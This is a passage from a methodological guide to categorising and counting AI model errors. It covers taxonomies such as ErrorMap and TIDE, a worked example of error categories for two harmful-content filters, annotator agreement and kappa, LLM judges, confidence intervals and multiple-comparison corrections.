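1. The model reads a wrong answer together with the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It works out what a correct answer needed and checks the wrong one against each requirement.
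2. It names the first major error in a short title of its own and adds a summary.
3. The model then receives a batch of up to 500 titles and groups them into categories, each with a description. It revises these as further batches arrive and reviews the list at the end. The limit is 25 categories.
4. It assigns each error to the single category that fits best, or to "other". Steps 3 and 4 can then repeat within each category, for up to three layers.

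For example, one answer failed to explain how John of Brienne became King of Jerusalem because it left out his marriage to Queen Maria. The model titled this error "Missing Historical Basis". It falls under "Background Context Omission", which is part of "Missing Contextual Details", which is part of "Missing Required Element".

ErrorAtlas is a fixed list that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built in this way. They collected the answers of 83 models on 35 datasets and sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, some 7,000 in all. ErrorMap sorted them into 17 categories:

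| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | 7.1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% |
| Nine smaller categories | 25.0% |
| Other, or too hard to analyse | 1.0% |

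The largest category consists of answers that leave out something the task required. These omissions appeared in 82 of the 83 models and 31 of the 35 datasets, yet Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found hardly any earlier work on them outside document retrieval.

Some of these omissions count as errors only because the reference answer is strict. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does. This counted as an error because the reference also listed 13 inactive ingredients, which many people asking the question would not have wanted. The share of omissions also depends on the choice of datasets. Fourteen of the 35 datasets test whether a model can call software functions correctly, where it is easy to leave out a field. On the three reasoning benchmarks mentioned earlier, missing elements made up only 8% of errors, while logical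 errors made up 35%.

When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt the list from a 15% sample with reworded prompts, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With a smaller model and a 5% sample, only 52% did.

ErrorMap needs answers that show how the model reached them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore left out many tasks, such as classification, in which the output is often just a label. Even with an explanation, the cause of an error can be unclear. If a model writes that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, the error may be a wrong fact or a confusion between the roles of two molecules. Many of the models they discuss by name, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old, so the share of errors in each category may not hold for current models.

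### Letting the results choose the groups

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, go back to sorting the questions, but use the models' scores to decide how. In their method, Tree-Induced Fine-Grained Diagnostic Evaluation (TIDE), a language model reads the questions and reference answers, but not the answers of the models under evaluation. It proposes ten ways to split the questions into two to five groups, for example by topic or by the number of steps needed. The software then calculates a gain for each proposal:

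gain = ½ × (fall in variance within models) + ½ × (rise in variance between models)

The first part of the gain is large if the split makes each model's results more uniform within the groups, and the second is large if it moves the models' average scores there further apart. To discourage lopsided splits, the software multiplies the gain by the ratio of the smallest group's size to the size it would have in an equal split. It rejects any split with a group of fewer than 100 questions, keeps the best of the rest, and repeats the process inside each group.

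For example, filters A and B both have a recall of 0.80. TIDE would reject a split into the four kinds of harm because only 50 messages give weapons instructions. Suppose a proposal combines these with the self-harm messages, giving groups of 600, 250 and 150. The variance of A's results falls from 0.16 to 0.13 and B's stays at 0.16, an average fall of 0.015. The variance between the two filters' recalls rises from 0 to 0.0075. The gain is about 0.011. Adjusting for group size reduces it to 0.005, which is above the minimum of 0.001 that Chen and colleagues set.

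Chen and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart overall. In a group of questions about anatomical structure, GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% and Claude 81.0%, while on contract law GPT-5.4 led 88.9% to 77.8%. They built the groups from half of the questions and checked them on the other half, where the ranking of each model's weak groups was similar (correlations from 0.70 to 1).

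In an older method, TextDiff, a language model directly compares examples of successes and failures and lists weaknesses. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the weak groups TextDiff identified scored at most 2.9 points below a model's overall accuracy, while TIDE's scored 20 to 33 points below. The comparison is a little unfair because TextDiff wasn't designed for this purpose. But choosing splits by score clearly matters to TIDE's results. When Chen and colleagues chose at random among the same proposed splits, the average drop shrank from 13.6 points to 1.5.

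Chen and colleagues criticise methods that examine only failures, because questions that are hard for every model can then look like a weakness of one model. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the shares in ErrorAtlas. But TIDE can't show why GPT-5.4 does badly on anatomy. A team could use TIDE to find a group of questions that a model does badly on, then sort the failures in that group by type of mistake. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues combined the two kinds of category on MMLU-Pro and found unexpectedly many factual errors in health questions, more than in history.

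### A list for filter A

Filter A made 200 misses and 200 false alarms. Misses and false alarms can have different causes even when their totals are similar. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a classifier of toxic comments made 120 misses and 118 false alarms. The misses tended to be indirect or rhetorical, while the false alarms contained political or emotional language. Filter A therefore needs separate categories for its misses and its false alarms.

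The filter gives only a score, with no reasoning to examine, so the categories have to describe features of the messages that probably misled it. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018), van Aken, Risch and colleagues did this for Wikipedia comments. In a sample of 200 misses, half contained no common swear word and 30% contained rare or misspelled words. Harmless comments with swear words were common among the false alarms. They also thought the original label was doubtful for 23% of the misses and 53% of the false alarms.

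More recent studies suggest further categories. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a safety filter that still needs improvement on harmless trigger words and harmful requests framed as role-play. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance video games, found that classifiers had trouble with disguised and culturally specific insults. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the filter LlamaGuard 3 often flagged slurs used in a reclaimed, non-hateful sense.

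A first list for filter A could look like this:

| Error | Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Implied harm | Hints, comparisons or sarcasm, with no openly harmful wording |
| Miss | Disguised or unfamiliar wording | Deliberate misspellings, code words, slang |
| Miss | Fictional frame | A harmful request presented as a story or role-play |
| Miss | Missing context | A message that is harmful only in light of earlier ones |
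| False alarm | Alarming word, harmless sense | "This homework is killing me" |
| False alarm | Quotation or report | Harmful words repeated in order to report or condemn them |
| False alarm | Reclaimed slur or friendly insult | Language that the people involved do not find hostile |
| False alarm | Talk about oneself | Someone describes their own distress without encouraging self-harm |
| Either | Doubtful label | The test set's label looks wrong |
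| Either | Other | Nothing above fits |

Readers should check the label first, since the filter may have been right and the label wrong. The company shouldn't correct these labels straight away, though. If it rechecks only the messages counted as errors, the corrections can only improve the filter's score.

A misspelled threat inside a story fits two categories. Readers can give each error one main label, which keeps each total at 200, and note a second label beside it. To choose the main label, they can correct the spelling or remove the story, then run the message through the filter again. If the filter flags the threat once the spelling is corrected, the main label is "disguised or unfamiliar wording". The kind of harm belongs in a separate column, so that the engineers can see whether the 60 missed self-harm messages have a different cause from the 60 missed harassment messages.

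*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) recommends starting with a short list of categories and adding new ones only for errors that keep recurring. If several similar messages collect under "other", the company can add a category for them, but readers then have to recheck the errors they have already labelled, because some may belong in the new category.

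## Assigning errors to categories and checking the assignment

Filter A made 400 mistakes, and the company now has ten categories to sort them into. Two careful people can put the same message in different categories. If that happens often, the totals depend on who sorted the messages, and the engineers may fix the wrong problem.

### A trial run with two readers

Each category needs a written definition, an example that belongs in it, and an example that nearly does. For the category "implied harm", the first example could be "It would be a shame if your dog got out". The second could be an open threat full of deliberate misspellings, which belongs under "disguised or unfamiliar wording" instead.

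Two readers then label the same sample, say 100 of the 200 misses, without seeing each other's labels. They shouldn't see a model's labels either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model pulled crowd workers' labels towards the model's own. Suppose the two readers use the label "implied harm" like this:

| | Reader 2: implied harm | Reader 2: another label |
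|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: implied harm | 35 | 15 |
| Reader 1: another label | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 messages, but some of that agreement could be luck. Reader 1 chooses "implied harm" for 50% of the messages and Reader 2 for 40%. If they picked at random at those rates, both would choose it for 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of messages and both would avoid it for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers fill:

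kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the usual labels, which date from 1977. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Researchers typically want at least 0.67 before they draw conclusions, but this threshold and the boundaries between labels are only conventions.

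The 20 disagreements are more useful to the company than the kappa. Reader 1 used "implied harm" for 15 messages that Reader 2 put elsewhere, and Reader 2 did the reverse for five. If most of the 15 are harmful only in light of earlier messages, the definition of "implied harm" overlaps with "missing context", and adding one sentence to the definition could separate the two categories. The readers should then test the revised definition on new messages, since they have already discussed the old ones.

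Disagreements often cluster in a few kinds of item. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person and a model checked 521 fields in references written by AI systems and reached a kappa of 0.67. Much of the disagreement came from two fields, the type of publication and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a paper). The person gave partial credit when, for example, the DOI belonged to the preprint of the right paper, while the model was stricter. Without those two fields, kappa was 0.84.

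Rare categories can produce a low kappa even when the readers nearly always agree. Suppose each reader assigns "reclaimed slur" to 6 of 100 false alarms, but only 2 of those messages are the same. The readers agree on 92 of the 100 messages: the 2 they both put in the category and the 90 they both left out. But chance agreement is 89%, so kappa is only 0.29.

Some researchers therefore add an adjusted kappa, which for two labels is 2 × observed agreement − 1, or 0.84 here. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports it because most of the labels in its data were "correct", which lowers the ordinary kappa. The adjusted kappa suits judging the labels as a whole, but the ordinary kappa of 0.29 matters more to someone studying the reclaimed slurs, because the readers agreed on only two of the ten messages that either of them put in that category.

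### Letting a model label the rest

Two people can read all 400 of filter A's mistakes. With tens of thousands, most teams would have a language model label them. The model should use the same fixed list of categories for every error, as *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) does for tables too large for a single request.

The model also has to label a sample that people have labelled, and agreement between the people shows what score to expect. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how AI models respond when users disagree with them, gave a judge model and a human expert the same written definitions. The model and the expert had a kappa of 0.52 on what became of the disputed claim. A second expert agreed with the first at only 0.54, so the mediocre score was mostly due to the distinction being hard to draw.

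Automatic labels can also agree with human labels less than people agree with each other. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), two people sorted 300 failures into six types with a kappa of 0.588 before they settled their differences. Labels from fixed rules matched the settled labels with a kappa of only 0.355. The researchers still used the automatic labels, but only for overall patterns.

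*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test needs at least three human labels for every item, and about 100 items are often enough. The software replaces one of each item's human labels, chosen at random, with the model's label, checks whether agreement within the group falls, and repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the model passes if the test rules out, at the 5% significance level, a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

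Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. When Omar and colleagues used the best of five prompting techniques for each pairing, the number rose to 95, though some of the gain probably comes from picking the best of five attempts. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so success on one labelling task is a poor guide to success on another. Errors can be hard to categorize, especially when the record is long. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that models reading whole conversations between AI agents could sometimes identify a broad category of failure, but struggled with finer categories that required tracing the failure to a particular turn.

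### Beesetty's study of one category

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, aimed to measure Compositional Collapse, a failure in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and later drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted school-level maths problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records, of which 1,546 had wrong answers.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each record with the reference answer and looked for evidence of three types of error: Collapse; Reasoning Drift, where the early steps are right but a later one introduces a mistake that spreads; and Format Instability, where the answer breaks a required layout. The judge could quote evidence for more than one type. A program then gave each failure one label. It checked for Collapse first, then for the others, and stopped at the first match. Failures with no evidence for any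 of the three went into a leftover category.

By this method, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. But 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together, because a model that drops part of a problem halfway through has also made a late error that spreads. When Beesetty tested for Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most common failure changed from Collapse, at 50%, to Drift, at 77%.

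The three tests can run in six orders. Across these orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. The 76.4% figure includes every failure with any evidence of Collapse, and the 26.4% figure includes only those with no evidence of anything else. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only one in a chart can't tell which it is.

The overlap also ranged from 10.9% of failures for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.3% for the weakest model, so the order of the tests can distort comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 5 was judging its own work, and Beesetty could not tell whether its failures were easier to classify or whether it had judged them more leniently. The overlap was still 38.7% without the four models that got less than 10% of the problems right.

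Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to judge 179 of the records. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly about whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also decided whether the failure was Collapse:

| | Native speaker: Collapse | Native speaker: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
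| Judge model: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, or 50.7%, when chance would give 45.7%. Kappa was 0.093, and the adjusted kappa was lower, at 0.014, so a skewed mix of labels does not explain the low kappa.

Such a low figure could mean that the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that the judge applied it differently from people. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers without seeing any earlier labels. These speakers marked 21 answers as unclear. On the other 121, agreement between the two sets of people was 0.659, while neither set's agreement with the judge exceeded 0.094. People could therefore apply the category consistently, and the problem lay with the judge.

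The disagreement came mostly from the instructions. The judge's definition covered parts of a problem that a model "noticed or invented", while the people's covered only parts it noticed. The judge had to search every record for every kind of failure, which may have made it more likely to report one, while the people answered one yes-or-no question. Only the people saw an example, and only the judge was told to grade against the reference answer. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the people's instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that all of them could label.

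Beesetty did not test which of the four differences mattered most. Both groups saw the same example, which could have led everyone to read the category in the same narrow way. Their agreement shows that the instructions work, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the definition is the one they want.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) has a similar mismatch. Eight annotators checked an automated judge without seeing its output, and the results differed greatly from those of an earlier check that used reconciled labels. The annotators had brief instructions, while the judge had a detailed scale with examples. The annotators also hardly agreed with one another (kappa was 0.135 on the items that several of them labelled), so better instructions for the judge alone would not have been enough.

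### When the question or the reference answer is wrong

The instructions explained only part of the gap between Beesetty's judge and the native speakers. The judge assigned Collapse 1.81 times as often as the speakers did, and most of the excess came from a few languages. Beesetty read the problems in those languages and found a bad translation.

One problem, which appeared in two wordings, asks what share of puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The reference answer of 89% counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted, while a careful reader of the translations would get 11%. None of the twelve models answered either wording correctly in Bengali or Chinese, and the evaluation counted the translator's mistake as a failure of reasoning. The judge labelled 27 of 32 such answers Collapse, while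 the two groups of people gave that label to 4 and 8 of them.

Outside the round of tests that contained this problem, the judge found Collapse only 1.17 times as often as the people did, a much smaller bias. Kappa was still just 0.180, so the judge and the people can report similar totals while disagreeing about which answers to count.

Beesetty also had a program compare the numbers in each translation. It caught a Chinese problem in which 40 vacant apartments had become 500, but it could not catch the missing spots because all the numbers were still there.

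A reference answer can also be correct and still make a good answer look wrong. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a model to recommend repairs for vehicle warranty claims. Another model scored 1,500 of its recommendations against the repairs that mechanics had recorded, and gave 81 of them less than 0.8 out of 1. Mo and colleagues read all 81:

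| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same repair in different words | 19 |
| Same repair at a different level of detail | 16 |
| One or more repairs missing | 17 |
| Right part, wrong repair | 6 |
| Wrong part | 23 |

In one of the 19, the model recommended replacing the tire, and the record said the same but added a note about an impact and driving on a flat. In one of the 16, the model wrote "sunroof assembly" and the record named the track and shade inside it. Mo and colleagues note that this kind of difference can affect estimates of labour and parts, so whether it counts as an error depends on how the output is used. Between 23% and 43% of the apparent errors were therefore not errors, depending on whether the 16 are counted as errors.

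The scoring model probably also missed some errors. When people scored 200 recommendations on the same scale, 18.5% fell below 0.8, compared with 5.4% of the 1,500 that the model scored. A team that reads only the low-scoring recommendations will not find the errors the model missed.

### Four checks before comparing categories

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

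1. **Report the overlap.** State what share of errors fit more than one category. For filter A this costs nothing, because the readers already note a second label beside the main one.
2. **Change the order.** If a program assigns labels through a series of tests, run it again with the order reversed. If the largest category changes, report the share of errors with any evidence for each category. These shares can add up to more than 100%.
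3. **Compare the judge with people on the same sample, including hard cases.** When only six languages had come back, Beesetty's judge and the native speakers found Collapse at nearly the same rate, 62.1% and 58.6%. Those were the languages in which the models did best, and the gap appeared only with the rest.
4. **Trace one-sided disagreements to the items behind them.** The faulty translation came to light this way.

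The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other evaluations. Beesetty's problems had only eight underlying structures, all from school maths, and the study examined one set of categories and focused on one failure. Each language had one reader per round, so the study can't separate the effect of a strict reader from the effect of the language. The sample was also too small to show whether the disagreements would change how the models rank. But the order of the categories can affect the results of any program that stops at the first match.

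### Why other studies report better results

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report much better figures for ErrorMap, in which a language model both creates the categories and assigns errors to them. They report that the categories covered 95.2% of about 7,000 errors. A second model agreed with the assigned category 92% of the time and accepted 91.1% of the written explanations of individual errors.

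These tests were easier than Beesetty's. To check a category, the second model chose the better fit between the assigned label and another drawn at random from the list. Random guessing would get half of these right. The random label would also rarely be the one most easily confused with the assigned label. If an error labeled Collapse could also be Drift, a checker choosing between Collapse and Format Instability would pick Collapse, and the overlap with Drift would go unnoticed. To check an explanation, the second model only had to accept or reject it, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge is much simpler than finding the error. A label could pass these tests even if another reader would have chosen a different one.

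Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they reworded the prompt and had the model explain the same errors again. They read 100 of the pairs of labels. In 75, the two labels described the same problem but differed in completeness or precision. In the other 25, they named different errors, so a quarter of these labels depended on the wording of the prompt. This may be because, as the researchers suggest, many errors have more than one reasonable description.

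Models can also match independent labels well if the categories are few and distinct. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the researchers switched off parts of a model and sorted the new errors into three types: incoherent text, failure to retrieve information and "other". One of them labelled 50 errors using the same instructions and material as the judge model, without seeing its labels. The researcher and the judge agreed on 39, for a kappa of 0.633. Kappa was 0.851 for the distinction that mattered most to the study, between incoherence and failed retrieval. An incoherent answer is easy to recognise, whereas spotting Collapse requires following a part of the problem through several steps.

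Automatic labels can be inconsistent even when people agree closely. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) examines how compressing models to save memory affects their reasoning. Two people labelled 300 outputs with a kappa of 0.906. A judge model labelled all 30,000 outputs, and a second round of automatic judging covered 600 of them. The two sets of automatic labels matched for 90.3% of the outputs with no failure, but for none of the 36 in "Confidence Snowballing", where one early mistake spreads through otherwise sound reasoning.

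Oladri and colleagues mark that category as less certain. One of their main findings is that it fell from 15.8% of a small model's wrong answers to almost none after compression, but this finding depends on labels that the second round of judging never reproduced.

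## Computing and comparing error rates by category

Once readers have labelled filter A's mistakes, the company can start counting. Sorted by kind of harm, the 200 misses look like this:

| Kind of harmful message | In the test set | Missed by A | Share of A's misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 600 | 60 | 30% | 10% |
| Fraud | 250 | 50 | 25% | 20% |
| Encouraging self-harm | 100 | 60 | 30% | 60% |
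| Weapons instructions | 50 | 30 | 15% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |

A category's share of misses is its number of misses divided by all 200 misses. Its miss rate, which equals 1 minus recall, is its number of misses divided by the number of messages in that category. Harassment and self-harm each account for 30% of the misses, but the filter misses 10% of harassment messages and 60% of self-harm messages.

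A simple formula connects the two columns:

share of errors = share of cases × (error rate in the category / overall error rate)

Self-harm messages account for 10% × (60%/20%), or 30%, of all misses. This share therefore depends on how many messages of each kind the testers collected. With 200 self-harm messages instead of 100, the miss rate would still be about 60%, but the share would rise to 46%.

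Filter B misses 20% of the messages in every category of harm, but 60% of its misses are harassment because 60% of the harmful messages are harassment. A pie chart of its misses would wrongly suggest that B is worse at catching harassment than other harms. Each category's share of the misses is still useful for planning, since it shows what fraction of the misses in this test a fix for that category could remove.

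### Comparing models

Shares are more misleading when people compare models, because they have to add up to 100%. If a model makes fewer errors of one type, its shares for the other types rise. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) asked four language models the same 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. GPT-5.6 left out something essential 24 times and Claude Opus 5 did so 21 times, which is nearly the same rate. But omissions were 23% of GPT-5.6's 103 errors and 16% of Opus 5's 132. The counts differ more for invented facts, with 6 for GPT-5.6 and 15 for Opus 5.

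In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had six language models translate between English and Arabic dialects. Errors of meaning made up 92.3% of the errors in translations from Mauritanian Arabic into English, but 11.8% in the other direction, where most errors involved the wrong dialect or level of formality. These percentages don't show whether the models made fewer errors of meaning when translating into Mauritanian Arabic or just many more errors of other kinds.

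Models can be compared by their share of the total errors when the same number of outputs are checked for each. In that study, annotators checked 50 translations by each model in each direction. From Egyptian Arabic into English, Command-R7B made 26.7% of all the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 11.8%, so Command-R7B made more than twice as many.

A high error rate in one category can also come from the cases themselves. In *LR-Robot*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models label 417 finance papers by topic and method. When one model got a paper completely wrong, the others often did too. Wei and colleagues blame vague abstracts and papers that belong in several categories, though wrong human labels would produce the same pattern. The company can check whether the cases are the cause by comparing its filters. B misses only 10 weapons messages, so it must catch at least 20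 of the 30 that A misses, which shows that a filter can catch those 20.

### Why precision is harder to break down

Recall can be computed for each kind of harm because every harmful message in the test set has a true kind, whether or not the filter caught it. Precision also depends on the false alarms, which are harmless messages and so have no true kind. Filter A gives a single score for harm in general, so its output doesn't show whether it mistook a harmless message for fraud or for a threat.

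If a filter labels each flagged message with a type of harm, the evaluator can group false alarms by label. Precision for "fraud" is then the share of messages flagged as fraud that actually are fraud. A self-harm message flagged as fraud lowers this figure, even though stopping the message was correct.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) uses this approach for programs that look for errors in translations. It calculates recall over the truly severe errors and precision over the errors that the program labeled severe. One program, GEMBA-MQM, had a recall of 39.6% and a precision of 51.1%. Combining the two into an F1 would be a mistake, because they count successes differently. A severe error that the program found but labeled minor counts as a success in recall but is not counted in precision.

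For a filter with only one score, the company could calculate precision for each kind of harm using all 200 false alarms each time. Filter A would get a precision of 40/240, or 0.17, for self-harm and 540/740, or 0.73, for harassment. Most of that gap comes from the test having six times as many harassment messages as self-harm messages. Each figure is the precision the filter would have if only that kind of harm occurred, and it is little help in finding which kind causes the false alarms.

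A better option is to sort the false alarms by the kind of harmless message. Suppose that 300 of the 9,000 harmless messages are from people describing their own distress, and that the filter blocks 60 of them. The false positive rate is 20% for these messages and 1.6% for the other 8,700, so harmless messages about the sender's own distress are about 12 times as likely to be blocked. To calculate these rates, the company needs to label the 200 false alarms and also know how common each kind of message is among the 8,800 harmless messages that passed, which it can estimate by having people read a random sample.

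### How much could be chance

Filter A caught 20 of 50 weapons messages. Another 50 messages of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different result, and a confidence interval shows how different. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small categories. If a filter catches a proportion p of n messages, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

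The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For a filter that catches 10 messages out of 10, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the recall were certain to be 1. The Wilson interval is 0.72 to 1.

| Messages tested | Interval if the filter catches 40% | Interval if it catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 to 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
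| 500 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

The intervals for A (40%) and B (80%) are well separated with 50 weapons messages, but with only 10 they overlap so much that the company couldn't tell whether the filters differ.

Because both filters processed the same messages, a more sensitive test compares them only on the messages where they disagree. With 10 messages, A would catch 4 and B would catch 8. The clearest case for B is that it catches everything A does plus four more. Even then, if the filters were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same filter one time in eight. With 50 messages, the least favourable case for B is that it alone catches 30 and A alone catches 10. Two equally good filters would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 450 tests.

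These calculations assume that the messages are independent. If the 50 weapons messages were ten requests, each reworded five times, the true uncertainty would be closer to that of ten messages. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) deal with this problem in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, which compares how well language models and people agree on the errors in a translation. They resampled whole source passages at random, with repeats, so that translations of the same passage stayed together. They did this 10,000 times and recalculated every agreement score each time. The method also works for measures such as F1 that have no simple interval formula.

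Testing many categories also makes it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If two filters were equally good in each of 14 categories and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 51%. With 20 categories, it would be 64%.

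The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the m p-values (the probabilities of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

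Published results show how much the choice matters. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial systems for interpreting speech from English to Chinese with 26 human interpreters. The study includes 12 tests of differences between groups, and Ding notes that the p-values are uncorrected. Eight are below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
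|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.003 | 0.008 and 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

Seven of the eight results remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and three under Bonferroni. The three best systems did worse than professional interpreters on both parts of an interview, but the difference on the second part is not significant under either correction. The difference on the first part (p = 0.016) is significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg.

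Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported, so it misses fewer real differences. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for weak categories, because the company can check any suspected weakness on new messages. Bonferroni makes more sense for a claim that one filter is safer than another. The difference between A and B on weapons messages remains significant even after Bonferroni correction for the four kinds of harm.

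A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it counts every test. Almaghout and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg to comparisons across languages and subject areas, but they don't mention it for a table that compares four models with people on 25 measures, most of them error categories. About three quarters of those 100 comparisons were significant. If there were no real differences, chance would produce five. Most of the significant differences must therefore be real, but a few of the smallest may not be. They left out two categories because fewer than five passages supported the human baseline.

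### What each type of error costs the total

To find out how much one type of error lowers a score, an evaluator can correct all errors of that type, leave the others alone and calculate the score again. For filter A, with its F1 of 0.800, this gives:

| Errors corrected | New F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 harassment misses | 0.835 | 0.035 |
| 50 fraud misses | 0.829 | 0.029 |
| 60 self-harm misses | 0.835 | 0.035 |
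| 30 weapons misses | 0.818 | 0.018 |
| All 200 misses | 0.909 | 0.109 |
| All 200 false alarms | 0.889 | 0.089 |

The F1 gains from correcting each of the four kinds of miss separately add up to 0.117, but correcting all of them together raises F1 by only 0.109. Each additional message the filter catches also increases the denominator of F1, so the next one raises F1 slightly less.

The best-known version of this method comes from computer vision. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) built a toolbox called TIDE, which has no connection with the 2026 method of the same name that splits questions into groups. The detectors they tested are now old, but the method is still a good model. An object detector draws a box around each object in a photo and names it. A box counts as correct if the name is right and the box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5, measured as the area they share divided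 by the area they cover together. TIDE sorts the errors into six types:

| Type | What happened |
|---|---|
| Classification | Right place, wrong name |
| Localisation | Right name, too little overlap |
| Both | Wrong name and too little overlap |
| Duplicate | A second box for an object already found |
| Background | A box where there is no object |
| Missed | An object the detector failed to find, unless one of the first two types explains it |

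The toolbox corrects one type of error at a time and recalculates average precision after each correction. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged here over all kinds of object. The detector Mask R-CNN scored 58.1 out of 100 when tested on tracing the outlines of objects. Correcting only its localisation errors would add 9.3 points, and correcting only its missed objects would add 7.5.

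As with F1, these gains are not additive. Removing every false positive would add 15.9 points to Mask R-CNN's score, and removing every false negative would add 17.8. Adding both gains to the original score gives 91.8, but a detector with neither kind of error would score 100. Correcting both kinds of error raises the score by more than the sum of the separate gains because fewer false positives raise the precision curve and fewer false negatives extend it, so the area under it grows like that of a rectangle that gets both taller and wider.

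An earlier toolkit made the gains add up by correcting the error types in sequence and keeping each correction in place. This overstated the importance of the types corrected last. When Bolya and colleagues corrected background errors earlier in the sequence, those errors appeared much less important. Similarly, Beesetty found that the order of the tests determined which failure looked most common.

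The method can also show changes that are not visible in the total score. An addition to Mask R-CNN meant to improve its outlines raised the score by only 0.2 points. It reduced the points lost to localisation errors from 9.3 to 7.8, as intended, but the losses from classification errors, background errors and missed objects each rose slightly.

How much each type of error lowers the score depends on the scoring rule. In another test of Mask R-CNN, localisation errors lowered the score by 6.2 points when the required overlap was 0.5, and by 55.1 points when it was 0.9. Faulty annotations, such as unmarked objects, also affect the results. They caused half of the 100 background errors with the highest confidence scores.

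A type of error also doesn't necessarily identify the part of the system that needs fixing. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that most of TIDE's localisation errors came from the part of the detector that names objects. In Ding's more direct test of causes, two raters compared each system's major errors with its transcript of the spoken English, and judged whether a correct transcript would probably have prevented each error. For the system that did best on the prepared speech, they judged that it would have prevented four of the five major errors in one part of that speech, but only 18% of those in part of the interview. Better speech recognition would probably help that system much more with speeches than with interviews.

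### Weighting errors by severity
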